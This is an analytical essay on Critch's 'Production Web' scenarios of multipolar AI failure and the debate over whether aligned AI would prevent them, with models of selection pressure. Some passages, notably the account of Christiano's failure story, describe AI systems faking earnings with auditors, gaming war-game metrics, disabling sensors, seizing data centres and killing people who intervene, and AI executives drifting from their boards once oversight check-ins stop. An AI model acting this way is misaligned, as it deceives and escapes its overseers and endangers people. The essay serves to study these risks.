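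Version 1d is a weaker example of an agent-agnostic process than the other three because it depends on organisations with unusual ability and a willingness to threaten people. They manipulate the news, buy off homeowners and send armed drones to heads of state. More scrupulous organisations might sell just as many goods without disarming every government that could stop them.

Regulators fail in all four versions. Critch writes that it does not matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually." But competition between companies does not guarantee that they will. In version 1c, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones, which is a plausible reason for regulators to fall behind. If the largest economies adopted common rules, much of that pressure would disappear, but they do not try this in any of Critch's versions.

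Critch describes a progression in which automation increases, human control declines, and humans finally go extinct. Competition might be enough to explain the automation. People lose control only if governments also fail, and they die out only if the companies then destroy what people need to live. In Critch and Russell's version, people might still prevent this. Evidence that businesses are automating therefore supports the beginning of the story much more than the end.

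Critch chose all the endings himself, so the agreement between the versions does not show that real economies would converge in the same way. He suggests only that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the market forces behind them seem realistic.

### Whether companies that do not automate fall behind

Those market forces depend on a testable premise, that companies lose ground if they do not automate. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023) reprints Adam Shimi's review of Critch's post, written for the LessWrong forum's review of posts from 2021. Shimi considered the post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, but found some of its assumptions unconvincing. A commenter under the post saw the main problem as Critch's assumption that a significant part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. The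 commenter objected that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against those that automate, but expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these problems.

Inefficiency might only delay the outcome. Suppose two companies start with equal sales, and the automated one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%. The slower company still has 39% of their combined sales after ten years, but only 9% after 50. If loyal customers or a protected market removed the difference in growth, the slower company's share would stop falling. A delay could still matter, because it would give governments more time to learn how the automated companies work and to agree on rules for them.

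Counting firms that use AI cannot settle whether the premise is true. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and the share that do has risen from a low base. But using AI to draft letters is very different from letting it run the company, and a firm may adopt it out of curiosity rather than because it would otherwise lose customers.

Profits are also an unreliable test of the premise, because Critch could be right even if automated companies earned no more than before. Companies may need years to reorganise around the software, and competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, as it did at the two petrol stations. If prices fell this way, automated companies' profits could stay flat while companies that had not automated lost money. A better test would compare the sales and survival of companies that automated with those of similar companies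 that did not.

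## Whether aligned AI systems would stop the process

In 2021, several researchers commenting on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* argued that the companies in the Production Web stories run on AI that fails its owners, and that aligned AI would prevent the ending. Paul Christiano, who defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, pressed this objection furthest. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also raised it, and Carl Shulman, who studies long-run risks from AI, extended it to governments. Their objection amounts to the replacement test that Critch's stories leave out, which is whether people would still die out if the same companies, under the same competition, used AI systems with better goals.

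### Why a company would stop serving its owners

Kosoy thought the management software and the autonomous organisations in the stories were not pursuing the goals of their users and owners, so she did not see why the stories called for anything beyond ordinary alignment research. Critch asked whether she inferred this misalignment from the bad ending or from a particular decision. He offered to explain how a highly aligned system could have made any decision that someone named.

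Christiano agreed that competition would make companies produce and save a great deal, as it already does with people. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and work about as efficiently as possible. But none of this determines how the company spends the proceeds. A robot factory run for its shareholders could match every rival's price and still spend its profits on water for them when water ran short. At the end of Critch's story, the machines keep getting electricity and new factories while farmland and oxygen run out. Christiano asked why aligned machines would not put the same effort into food and air. He also asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain to its worried board what was happening.

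Another commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a second company whose shares they also own. This is a fair complaint about companies' instructions, and a company that perfectly obeyed an instruction to raise its share price could do a lot of harm. But the complaint explains the ending less well, because shareholders who learned they were about to run out of oxygen would presumably change the instructions, and an aligned company would follow the new ones.

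From Critch's replies, Kosoy reconstructed his argument in four steps:

1. Any method for aligning one AI system with one principal costs some capability.
2. In a competitive market, systems that cannot cooperate either go out of business or give up alignment for capability, and the result is a catastrophe.
3. Systems that can cooperate will make deals that let them all stay aligned.
4. Once people know how to build cooperative systems they will want to, because such systems also gain from their deals, so research that produces this knowledge prevents the catastrophe.

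Kosoy thought the argument had merit but doubted that people would need to do the research in step 4. If each system is aligned with its principal, the principals can ask their systems to work out how to cooperate. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw some chance that others were doing the same. She considered it plausible, but not certain, that cooperation reduces to single-agent alignment in this way. She also argued that competition would make alignment itself harder if misaligned systems were already in use, because an aligned system would have to compete with them without its safety reducing its capability. She suspected that this was impossible in the strict sense, and that aligned systems would need a large head start.

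### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to treat alignment as a quantity, since researchers are more likely to find ways of increasing it than of guaranteeing that it is perfect. Rounding a number close to 1 up to 1 seemed unsafe to him, because 1 to the millionth power is 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is less than one in 10⁴³.

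The arithmetic is right, but errors multiply like this only under certain conditions. If a company's software makes a million separate decisions and gets 0.01% of them wrong, the company has 100 bad decisions and is still 99.99% of the way to what its owners wanted. The errors multiply if each decision starts from the result of the one before and passes on only 99.99% of its value, as in Scott Alexander's long chain of companies that each serve the next slightly imperfectly. They also multiply if a single bad decision is fatal, because the owners then survive only if all million decisions are good. If somebody restores the chain to its full value after every 1,000 steps, though, the value never falls below about 90%.

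The dispute therefore depends partly on whether anything corrects the errors. Critch mentioned a possible "basin of convergence", in which a system close enough to perfect alignment would tend to move closer, perhaps because it wanted its owners to find and fix its faults. He doubted that the basin was wide, or that anyone could define it without considering how the system's other stakeholders would bargain.

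Christiano was willing to discuss alignment as a matter of degree, but he still placed the systems in the stories very low on any scale of alignment, because they know they could do something much better for their principals and do not care. In his view, the events in the stories are dangerous exactly to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

Another comment gave an example of how slight misalignment could still end badly. Two AI systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to their own control of resources. They are trained to play Nash equilibria, in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The only equilibrium is a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable.

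Whether such a game is possible depends a good deal on how many systems play it. Suppose human welfare and a system's control of resources both run from 0 to 100, with welfare starting at 100 and control at 0. Each system's score is 0.9 times welfare plus 0.1 times its own control. There are 20 systems, and each can seize resources that raise its control by 50 points but lower welfare by 5. The seizure adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 to its score and subtracts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so each system goes ahead and welfare falls to zero. Every system ends with a score of 5, when all of them would have scored 90 by holding back. This is a bargaining failure, since they failed to reach an agreement that all of them would have preferred. With two systems, each able to do 50 points of damage, a seizure would subtract 45 from a system's score and add only 5, so neither would attempt it.

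More alignment would also solve the problem. With 20 systems, the seizures stop once each gives human welfare a weight of about 91%. With 1,000 systems, each doing a tenth of a point of damage, the weight has to be about 99.8%. This gives some support to Critch's warning about numbers close to 1, because the same small fault does more harm when the damage is spread over more systems. But the example assumes that the systems cannot make a deal, and the commenter who proposed it gave two reasons to doubt it. A system that acted on what people would approve of would not play an equilibrium that people would hate, and systems so bad at bargaining might cripple each other before they acquired much.

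### Boards that stop checking

Pressed for an example of a decision an aligned chief executive might make, Critch described a company whose automated chief executive holds regular "alignment check-ins" with its board. The directors tell it what they think of its decisions, which keeps it closer to their wishes. Eventually they notice that the meetings are slowing the company down, and they tell the system to act without consulting them. It may warn them that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they reach no agreement, and Critch named antitrust law as one of the obstacles.

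On Critch's account, the system is highly aligned because it follows the instruction to go faster. Its alignment then declines step by step, and the directors approve each step given what their rivals are doing. Critch thought companies would manage to reach agreements on simple objectives, such as production, but not on complicated ones, such as protecting human values.

Christiano replied that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting further from what the owner really wants. He would expect this behaviour if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing machine-learning systems in charge. He wrote that a system is also misaligned if it behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its other actions will lead to that person's death. He granted that an aligned system is not automatically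 good at bargaining.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Under Christiano's definition, an AI chief executive that tries to do what the board wants is still aligned if it makes more mistakes because it has less guidance, but one that carries on knowing the board would object is not. Critch's description fits both. Near the end of the story, only the first would tell the directors that the company was using up their drinking water.

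How much the check-ins slow a company down also depends on how well aligned its AI system is. A company that makes a million decisions a day would fall behind if its directors reviewed them all. But a system that was honestly trying to help could bring them the three that mattered most, and one short meeting a month would barely slow the company down. The directors need frequent, time-consuming checks only if they cannot trust the system to choose which decisions to show them. So at least some of the competitive pressure in Critch's example comes from imperfect alignment, and better alignment would reduce it.

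One participant suspected that Critch and Christiano had different ideas of how hard the check-ins would be. If a single team could do one in a couple of days, the system seems only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that companies will not spare even that much time. If each check-in took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the misalignment looks much more serious. The participant also thought Critch's approach made most sense if institutions and constant monitoring could keep somewhat misaligned systems in check indefinitely, while Christiano would rather remove the misalignment.

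Another asked why the automated chief executives would not propose a way out themselves. Each could tell its board where the acceleration was leading, then approach the other companies, many of whose systems would also be looking for an agreement. Antitrust law might forbid the companies to agree on prices or output, but it would hardly stop them from asking their governments for a common rule.

Christiano also found the story hard to reconcile with Critch's earlier argument that reliability is by far the most important factor in whether companies deploy a technology. If so, companies should refuse the less reliable systems that they adopt in the Production Web. Critch answered that reliability only has to reach a threshold. He expected companies to require systems reliable enough to protect their own competitive position, which is a lower standard than being safe for humanity when everyone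 uses them. This is a plausible account of how companies buy software, but it doesn't resolve Christiano's puzzle about the shareholders, who eventually receive nothing from the companies they own.

### What it costs to keep human values

Step 2 of Kosoy's reconstruction assumes that alignment puts companies at a substantial competitive disadvantage. Critch feared that entities with no plan except to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought that the purely acquisitive entities would win, but "very, very slowly". He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% and someone else only 95%, the second person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

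He did not show his working, but a simple model gives a figure of the same order. Suppose everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved. If the average saver reinvests a share *S*, someone else reinvests *s*, and the economy grows by a factor *G*, then that person's share of total wealth is multiplied by

*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1).

With *G* = 10,000, *s* = 0.95 and *S* = 0.99, the result is about 0.69, a loss of 31%, so Christiano's estimate was rather pessimistic for his own side of the argument. For someone who saves 50%, the result is about 0.01, a loss of 99%.

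The person who saves half still becomes about 100 times richer while losing nearly all of their relative position. If people mainly need food, houses and medicine, they can afford these many times over. But a share that has fallen by 99% may not protect them if they need enough power to stop others from taking what they have. Christiano recognised this danger, and thought competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights, a race for resources in space, or war between blocs that save at different rates.

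Assuming a constant savings rate may also overstate the cost of human needs, because keeping people alive takes a roughly fixed amount rather than a fixed share of a growing income. A family might own some capital and spend half its initial income every year, however rich it becomes, while its rivals reinvest everything. When the rivals' capital has grown 10,000-fold, the family's has grown about 5,000-fold. Its share has fallen by half, with nearly all of the loss coming early, and will fall almost no further. But a family that needs all its initial income can never reinvest anything, and its share falls by 99.99%. People who own little and live on wages, which automation may take away, would be even worse off.

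In his reply, Critch accepted that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a large advantage early in a period of rapid change with several competing powers. In the model, early losses also matter most, but they are not ruinous for people who start with enough capital, or whose governments tax the fast growers on their behalf. Christiano noted that taxes typically move far more from high savers to low savers than this kind of competition does.

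"Slowly" here refers to growth, not years. An economy has to double about 13 times to grow 10,000-fold. This takes more than three centuries at 3% growth a year, but only a little over 13 years for an automated economy that doubles every year.

The formula also applies when something other than consumption slows growth. Suppose keeping people in charge reduces a company's growth rate by a tenth. By the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it will have grown about 4,000-fold, and its size relative to theirs will have fallen by 60%. If human control halves its growth rate, it will have grown only 100-fold, and its relative size will have fallen by 99%. Christiano believed that the overhead of preserving human values was extremely low unless single-agent alignment turned out to be hard. Critch expected coordination costs to be high by default. Neither offered a measurement, though the result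 depends heavily on how much growth is slowed.

### A subculture that rivals copy

Christiano asked what advantage the power-seekers were supposed to have. Critch answered with a hypothetical example of two cultures, A and B, which both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business than about those values. It makes A more productive, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and agree on limits. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop in order to keep up. These small advantages add up until people who do not care whether humanity survives hold most of the power, and later they lose control as well.

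Critch specified that the subculture's technology is aligned with its members. The story therefore does more to separate the two explanations than the Production Web does, because the AI does what its principals want. It would be a case in which single-agent alignment was not enough. But the humans have the bad preferences instead of the machines, so the outcome still depends on what some of the agents want.

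Christiano was not satisfied, because people who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later, and he wanted to know why the subculture would beat them. He considered three possible explanations. The subculture might be willing to use misaligned AI, but Critch had ruled this out. It might save more, but B could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life with a small fraction of its initial wealth. Or it might coordinate better, since Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, had suggested that groups with unified values might outcompete mixed ones for this reason. For instance, a laboratory that shares its customers' values can give them its results without haggling over the price.

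Critch took up the last of these. He feared that members of B who invested to gain influence would often find it easiest to fund or copy organisations like those of the subculture. Such organisations would become more common and work well together because they all wanted power. Christiano replied that this explains how the subculture keeps a lead but not how it gets one. He also thought "shared values" was the wrong description of the Production Web, whose companies compete for profit.

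He asked for a concrete case. Suppose the United States and China each have a widget industry, and the two industries are expected to cooperate better than the two countries do. The American companies might give their technical discoveries to the Chinese ones. But companies that gave discoveries away would do worse than companies that sold them, so competition would select against the generous ones. The United States would also want its companies to sell the discoveries.

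Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. If a steel monopoly and a machinery monopoly each add a large markup to what they sell the other, both can end up with fewer sales and lower profits than if they had agreed on lower prices. But their owners would welcome the extra profit, so the deal alone would not turn either company against its owners. Critch also claimed that companies would come to rely on the parts of themselves that bargained best, and that these parts would care less about human existence than the company as a whole because competition selected them for speed and simplicity. To support this, he would have to show that a fast negotiator cannot also represent the company faithfully.

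In the later version he wrote with Stuart Russell, the software learns its goals by imitating business leaders. That makes the drift easier to understand, but a system that imitates business leaders is not necessarily trying to do what its own board wants.

### Honest advisers and powerful governments

Shulman argued that governments would step in before the companies could finish. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economic output of more than $40 trillion at the time, and China had more than $14 trillion. Great powers regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, over far smaller dangers than the end of humanity. They have also so far avoided nuclear war with each other.

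Aligned AI advisers would warn the leaders of these governments that an unregulated race would kill them along with everyone else. Shulman required only that the systems be good enough not to lie blatantly to their principals about the approaching extermination of humanity. The advisers could also help officials identify and suppress a domestic company that threatened the state. Internationally, a handful of governments could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain and strong enough to give up a good deal of growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman made an important exception for the case where AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the leading powers could stop them.

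His argument gives a reason to doubt that regulators eventually fall behind, as they do in all the Production Web stories. It is strongest when the danger comes with a clear warning and would kill the leaders themselves. Critch's subculture is meant to avoid presenting such a danger by making changes too small to get the leaders to negotiate. An honest and capable adviser might still add up the small changes and warn of their total effect, but leaders often neglect gradual problems even when they understand them.

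Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up control over AI. Critch himself saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would progressively reduce both the safety of their technology and their control over it until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a unipolar world takeover at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments more willing to regulate the industry.

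Shulman gave no percentage in reply. He thought that the two countries might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even if both had aligned advisers, though they probably would not. He found it really hard to imagine competition between company boards leading to extinction without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. He thought competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, and that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch's 10% does not contradict this, because a race to the bottom could kill everyone through misaligned AI. Testing Shulman's claim would require the odds of extinction given that each system was well aligned, which neither man stated.

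A commenter then constructed a version of Flash War in which alignment does not help. Two governments hand most of their military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are extremely competent at making them. The systems, trying to help, recommend hair-trigger threats, explain them openly and persuade their governments in good faith that this is the best strategy. Something sets off the threats, and people do not intervene, either because the fighting moves too fast or because leaders think it safer to leave the machines in charge. At every step, both the people and the machines believe they are doing what is best for their own side.

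These systems are aligned by Christiano's definition, since they are mistaken about the world and not indifferent to their principals. Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without direction from human leaders to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger, so a disastrous war should not come as a surprise. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see a system beat people at many other tasks and assume it would also beat them at deterrence. Competition could rush leaders, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because earlier research on cooperation had given them good simulations and tools for inspecting how the systems reason about one another.

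This is the best counterexample in the exchange to the view that aligned systems would stop the process. But it does not show a process whose outcome is independent of its agents, because a more competent pair of systems would warn against the threats or find a safer way to deter an attack. The outcome passes the replacement test for goals, at least within this story, but fails it for abilities.

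### Christiano's own failure story

Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a story with a similar course, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. Outer alignment means giving a system a training objective that reflects what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective. In the story, inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem. Christiano also assumed that outer alignment would be somewhat harder, and that society would handle AI more competently, than he expected.

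Machine-learning systems begin to run factories, choose investments and design weapons. Before long people cannot tell whether a factory design is good, so they judge the systems by results. In early failures, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake earnings, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the communications from it look fine. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds that come to light months later, adding cameras and satellites, and auditing the auditors, and the systems learn to avoid anything that will ever look suspicious.

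For a while this works, and people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. But the automated systems increasingly build and run the sensors too, and their only real goal is that nobody reports a problem. Some systems act as watchdogs and issue warnings, but people can no longer tell the real ones from the false ones. In the end machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the records with a constant stream of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The outcome is perfect by the machines' standards, but it leaves humanity dead or powerless.

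Competition matters in this story too. The United States could shut down the automated economy, but according to the forecasts, the country would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Governments pass rules to make drones safer, but prefer rules that don't reduce their countries' competitiveness. Judged only by its growing economy, baffled regulators and rivalry between states, this story would be hard to distinguish from the Production Web.

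Christiano nevertheless wrote, in answer to a question from Critch, that every machine in his story is misaligned. Each looks for plans whose outcomes people will judge to be good in hindsight, and together they produce such outcomes. None of them was trying to help people but was thwarted by how the machines interacted. An aligned watchdog would have explained to its users how the sensors were likely to fail and advised them how to prevent it. The Ponzi scheme involves several pieces of software, but one of them prepares a misleading financial statement even though it can predict that its user will object. Christiano therefore thinks it makes sense to change that component's motives.

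He accepted that other changes could have averted the disaster, such as people foreseeing it and making deals to prevent it, more institutions having forward-looking leaders, or a competent world government. He added that alignment would be enough to avoid the Production Web but not every existential risk that AI creates or makes worse. Rohin Shah later gave failures of alignment and failures of coordination more equal weight.

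The pace of change affects how much those other remedies can do. Christiano set the story over about three years, in which the world goes from slightly strange to beyond human comprehension, and guessed that the real figure would be between three and 30 years. More time would make the story much less frightening, because people could use it to solve the problems. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave another reason why people might not keep up. Today they often have to understand a task quite well to put an AI system to work on it, but AI may take over that preparation too.

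### What another researcher should work on

Critch and Christiano both wanted progress on alignment and on cooperation, but they disagreed about which would gain more from one additional person. Critch's research interests include open-source game theory and easing the races between companies and nations. He thought technology companies would try hard anyway to make their systems do what they want. He did not want Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields. But he thought a newcomer who cared about human extinction would do more good by working on relations among many AI systems and many principals, because those relations affect what the principals ask their systems to do.

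Christiano answered that few people were yet working on alignment, so each additional person made a large proportional difference. He added that fields are hard to expand quickly, and fast progress in AI might leave little time to catch up. He also doubted that commercial incentives would be enough, since many customers would be reasonably happy with systems that pleased the board and passed every audit that people could understand. Shulman was sceptical of technical work on how AI systems learn to interact, because aligned systems could do that work themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI.

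In December 2021 Christiano told the AXRP podcast that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This estimate allows for the chance that people succeed at alignment. If he knew that they would fail as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100% of the future's value. His estimate is not directly comparable to Critch's 10% for a race that ends in extinction, because Christiano was estimating an average loss, while Critch was estimating the probability of one kind of event, which might itself involve misaligned AI.

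## Selection pressure and other reasons an outcome survives a change of agents

When Christiano asked why power-seeking groups would beat the rest, Critch answered in part that competition would select for them. In his original post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he also expects competition to select for companies that produce quickly, and he describes competitive pressure to produce as a control loop "eliminating slower and less powerful production processes (such as humans)".

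One objection is that a robust agent-agnostic process is only selection pressure under a new name. Selection pressure is the tendency of some traits to spread because their bearers survive, grow or are copied more than others. Biologists and economists have long studied it using equations and data that Critch's notion lacks. If companies with human managers go bankrupt and automated companies take their customers, selection already explains why it doesn't matter which companies automate first.

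Later in 2021, Ramana Kumar, an AI researcher whom Critch thanks for comments on the post, drew a contrast that seems to support this objection, though it doesn't show that selection produces the endings of Critch's stories. He suggested that one can explain how the future turned out either by saying that someone wanted it that way ("intelligence") or by saying that selective forces favoured it ("evolution"), and he listed Critch's processes under evolution. To make the two categories exclusive, he counted every case in which nobody was trying to produce the outcome as evolution. The price war between two petrol stations therefore counts as evolution because neither owner wants to end up without a profit, even though both stations may stay open throughout. Kumar's label fits Critch's stories for the same reason, since nobody in them wants the ending.

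### Measuring selection

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't mention genes, and Hendrycks (2023) applies them to ideas and web browsers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He notes that later versions can resemble earlier ones through imitation as well as reproduction.

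The geneticist George Price found a way to separate selection from other causes of change. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives Price's equation for organisms, but it works equally well for companies. Let *x* be a company's share of its industry's sales at the start of the year, *x*′ its share at the end, and *w* the factor by which its sales grow. Let *z* be 1 if the company is automated and 0 if it is not. With a bar for the average across the industry, weighted by sales, the change in the automated share is

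Δz̄ = Cov(*w*/w̄, *z*) + Σ *x*′Δ*z*.

The covariance is the part due to selection, and it is positive if automated companies grow faster than the others. The sum is the part due to companies changing their own practices, with each company's change weighted by its size at the end of the year. Harris calls this part mutation, but for companies "adaptation" is a better word.

Suppose ten companies each sell €10 million worth of goods a year, and five of them are automated. The automated companies grow by 20% and the others don't grow. After a year, the automated companies sell €60 million out of €110 million, so their share has risen from 50% to 54.5%, entirely through selection. If two of the other companies also automate during the year, the automated share is €80 million out of €110 million, or 72.7%. Selection contributes 4.5 percentage points of that increase, and adaptation contributes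 18.2, or four-fifths. Through selection alone, the automated share would take about 12 years to reach 90%.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't explain why anything happened. The covariance would be just as large if the automated companies grew only because they happened to be in cities with growing populations. We also can't learn from the equation whether the two converts switched because they feared bankruptcy or because they had an enthusiastic new manager.

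The result also depends on what one counts as the population. If ways of running a company are what compete, with companies as their hosts, then each conversion would be a success for automation and a loss for human management, and the entire change would count as selection. This definition saves the objection to Critch but makes it very weak, because any change of practice would then count as selection, even people opening umbrellas when it rains.

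### Four mechanisms

Elimination is selection in the narrow sense, and it removes agents without changing any of them. The economist Armen Alchian illustrated this in 1950. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, because cars on the other roads will run out of petrol. None of the travellers needs to know about the petrol or change course. Alchian thought selection works on companies in markets in much the same way. Those that make a profit survive, whether through planning or luck, and they do not need to maximise it.

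His prediction holds whatever the travellers want, which is what Critch needs for the replacement test, in which agents with different goals take over the roles. But it fails if nobody takes the road with the petrol stations, because elimination can only preserve traits that some agent already has. So if someone aligned nine companies out of ten, elimination could undo her work by favouring the tenth, but not if she had aligned that one too.

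Incentives can change what agents do without driving anyone out of business. The owner of a petrol station can match her rival's price within minutes, long before either runs out of money. Incentives therefore work much faster than elimination, but only on agents who care about what is at stake. An owner who would rather close than undercut her neighbour can ignore them.

Organisations also train people for roles or recruit those who already suit them. A bank that hires traders for their appetite for risk, and promotes the boldest, will keep taking risks even after all its traders have been replaced. Recruitment resembles elimination, except that it excludes unsuitable people before they join. Training can preserve an outcome through a complete change of staff because newcomers learn the old goals. Similarly, if management software learned its goals by imitating business leaders, as in Critch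 and Russell's story, a new copy trained on the same examples would probably pursue much the same goals.

The last mechanism is coordination on a convention, such as driving on the left. Each driver keeps left because the others do, and would keep right if they all switched. In a talk called *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described how AI could upset a convention. In parts of London where tables are hard to get, an AI assistant could book several restaurants and let its user choose later. Restaurants can tolerate one person doing this, but if everyone does it, they have to charge for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone. People could always have made all those calls themselves, but the old arrangement survived because few would bother.

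Leibo calls this an "equilibrium selection risk". The phrase comes from game theory, where selection means which of several stable outcomes a group settles on, not who survives, so every restaurant and diner may still be there afterwards. Each assistant also does what its user wants. Leibo expects such changes to take months or a few years, because each person who changes gives others more reason to follow. He says a new technology can also move people to a better convention. His example illustrates that a convention can survive any number of changes in who takes part and still collapse when an action becomes easy.

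| Mechanism | What happens to an agent that does not fit | What would stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| **Elimination** | It shrinks or closes | Protection from losses, or no rival that fits |
| **Response to incentives** | It bears a cost until it changes its behaviour | Different payoffs, or agents that accept the cost |
| **Training or recruitment** | It learns to fit, or never gets the role | Different training or entry rules |
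| **Convention** | It is out of step until it rejoins the others | Enough agents changing together |

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a broader distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) between filtering processes and equilibrium processes. A filtering process lets through only things that fit a pattern. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings, and the adjustments together produce the pattern. Elimination and recruitment are filters, while incentives and conventions lead to equilibria. Training fits neither category well, because it changes what an agent wants or can do. The objection to Critch treats all these mechanisms as filters.

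### The walk, the war and the web

The walk to the restaurant depends on a convention, since each walker goes there because the others are going. No kind of walker becomes more common along the way, so the covariance in Price's equation is zero.

In Flash War, each country threatens annihilation because the other does, which is a response to incentives. An army can also make retaliation more likely by drilling its officers and refusing the post to anyone who seems likely to hesitate. Selection has little to do with this, because two countries are a very small population and a war that kills everyone leaves no survivors to pass anything on. The story would be the same if both countries were only a year old, even if today's governments did inherit their habits from states that survived because they had a good deterrent.

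The Production Web involves all four mechanisms. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, and managers buy the software because it raises profits. Developers tune the software until it generates productive business practices. The switch to digital currencies is partly a matter of convention, since a currency is useful to a company only if other companies accept it.

Critch comes closest to discussing the difference between selection and adaptation when he compares two versions of the story. In one, automated alternatives replace the banks, and in the other, some banks automate themselves. He writes that the competitive pressure favors neither version, as long as machines end up managing the money. In Price's equation, the replacement would count as selection and the banks' own decision to automate as adaptation. Critch therefore leaves out the distinction the objection depends on.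 The omission doesn't matter for predicting the end of human banking, but a government that wanted to prevent it would need the distinction, because a rescue fund for human-run banks would do nothing to stop their directors from automating.

The mechanisms can also follow one another. Critch's stories reminded some of his peers of Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and answers "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, meaning that no particular person does. In one of his examples, a lake has 1,000 fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, and a filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month. If all the owners run filters, each farm earns $700. But an owner who switches hers off saves $300 and loses only $1.

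Incentives are enough to start the decline. Once 700 owners have switched off their filters, though, a farm that still runs one earns $1,000 − $300 − $700 = $0, while a polluting farm earns $300. If the remaining clean farms close, the decline that began with incentives ends with elimination. An inspector who arrived afterwards and found only polluters might conclude that the market had eliminated the clean farms, although most of the polluters had once run filters themselves.

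### When selection depends on who came first

Selection does not guarantee an agent-agnostic outcome. Suppose two payment networks compete, and people prefer the one their friends use, so that each network's yearly growth rate equals its market share. A network that starts with 60% of the market grows by 60% in the first year while its rival grows by 40%, so its share rises to about 63% and eventually approaches 100%. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, because the networks differ, keep their designs and spread at different rates, but the rival would have won if it had started with 60%.

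If one network protects its users' privacy and the other sells their data, the winner may be whichever launched first. The prediction that one network will dominate is then agent-agnostic, but which kind of network dominates depends on the agents. A regulator could remove much of the leader's advantage by requiring the networks to exchange payments. Gilbert, again writing as tkgilbert, saw particular market failures as the most likely route to disaster among several powerful actors, and similarly suggested that they might require new antitrust enforcement against AI companies.

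Harris's model of AI systems that design their own successors gives the starting point even more influence. He represents the possible programs as a branching tree. Each program determines which successors it proposes, and people decide how much computing power to give each one, which is its fitness. Fitness can fall, because a program could design a worse one, which designs a worse one still, until nothing works. Harris proves that fitness converges on a maximum if it is bounded and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of copies of itself. But this is the maximum reachable from the first program, and a different first program could lead to different designs.

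### Selection that would happen

In 1996 the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that selection can help explain a pattern even when none is taking place, because selection would restore the pattern if something disturbed it. He called this virtual selection. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit 2000) defends explanations of why a pattern is robust, even if they don't explain how it arose or what has sustained it so far. Pettit was answering critics of functionalist explanations in social science, which explain a custom by its benefits. The critics call these explanations empty black boxes because often nobody can describe how the benefits would have produced the custom.

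Suppose every company in an industry has used automated purchasing for 20 years. The selection and adaptation terms in Price's equation have both been zero every year, because the companies have neither differed in this respect nor changed. No selection is occurring, so it can't be what keeps human buyers away now. But if a new director brought them back, her company would lose orders to faster rivals until it restored the software or closed. Similarly, a thermostat leaves the heater off while a room is warm enough but turns it on if the room cools.

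This is the best reason to think that robustness involves more than actual selection. Critch's claim is also about what would happen after a disturbance or a change of agents, which we couldn't infer even from a complete record of past growth rates. An outcome can also be restored without elimination. In the purchasing example, the director will probably change her mind long before her company fails.

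However, virtual selection supports only part of what Critch predicts. It could explain why an automated economy would stay automated, but not why an economy run by people would become automated, which is what his stories describe.

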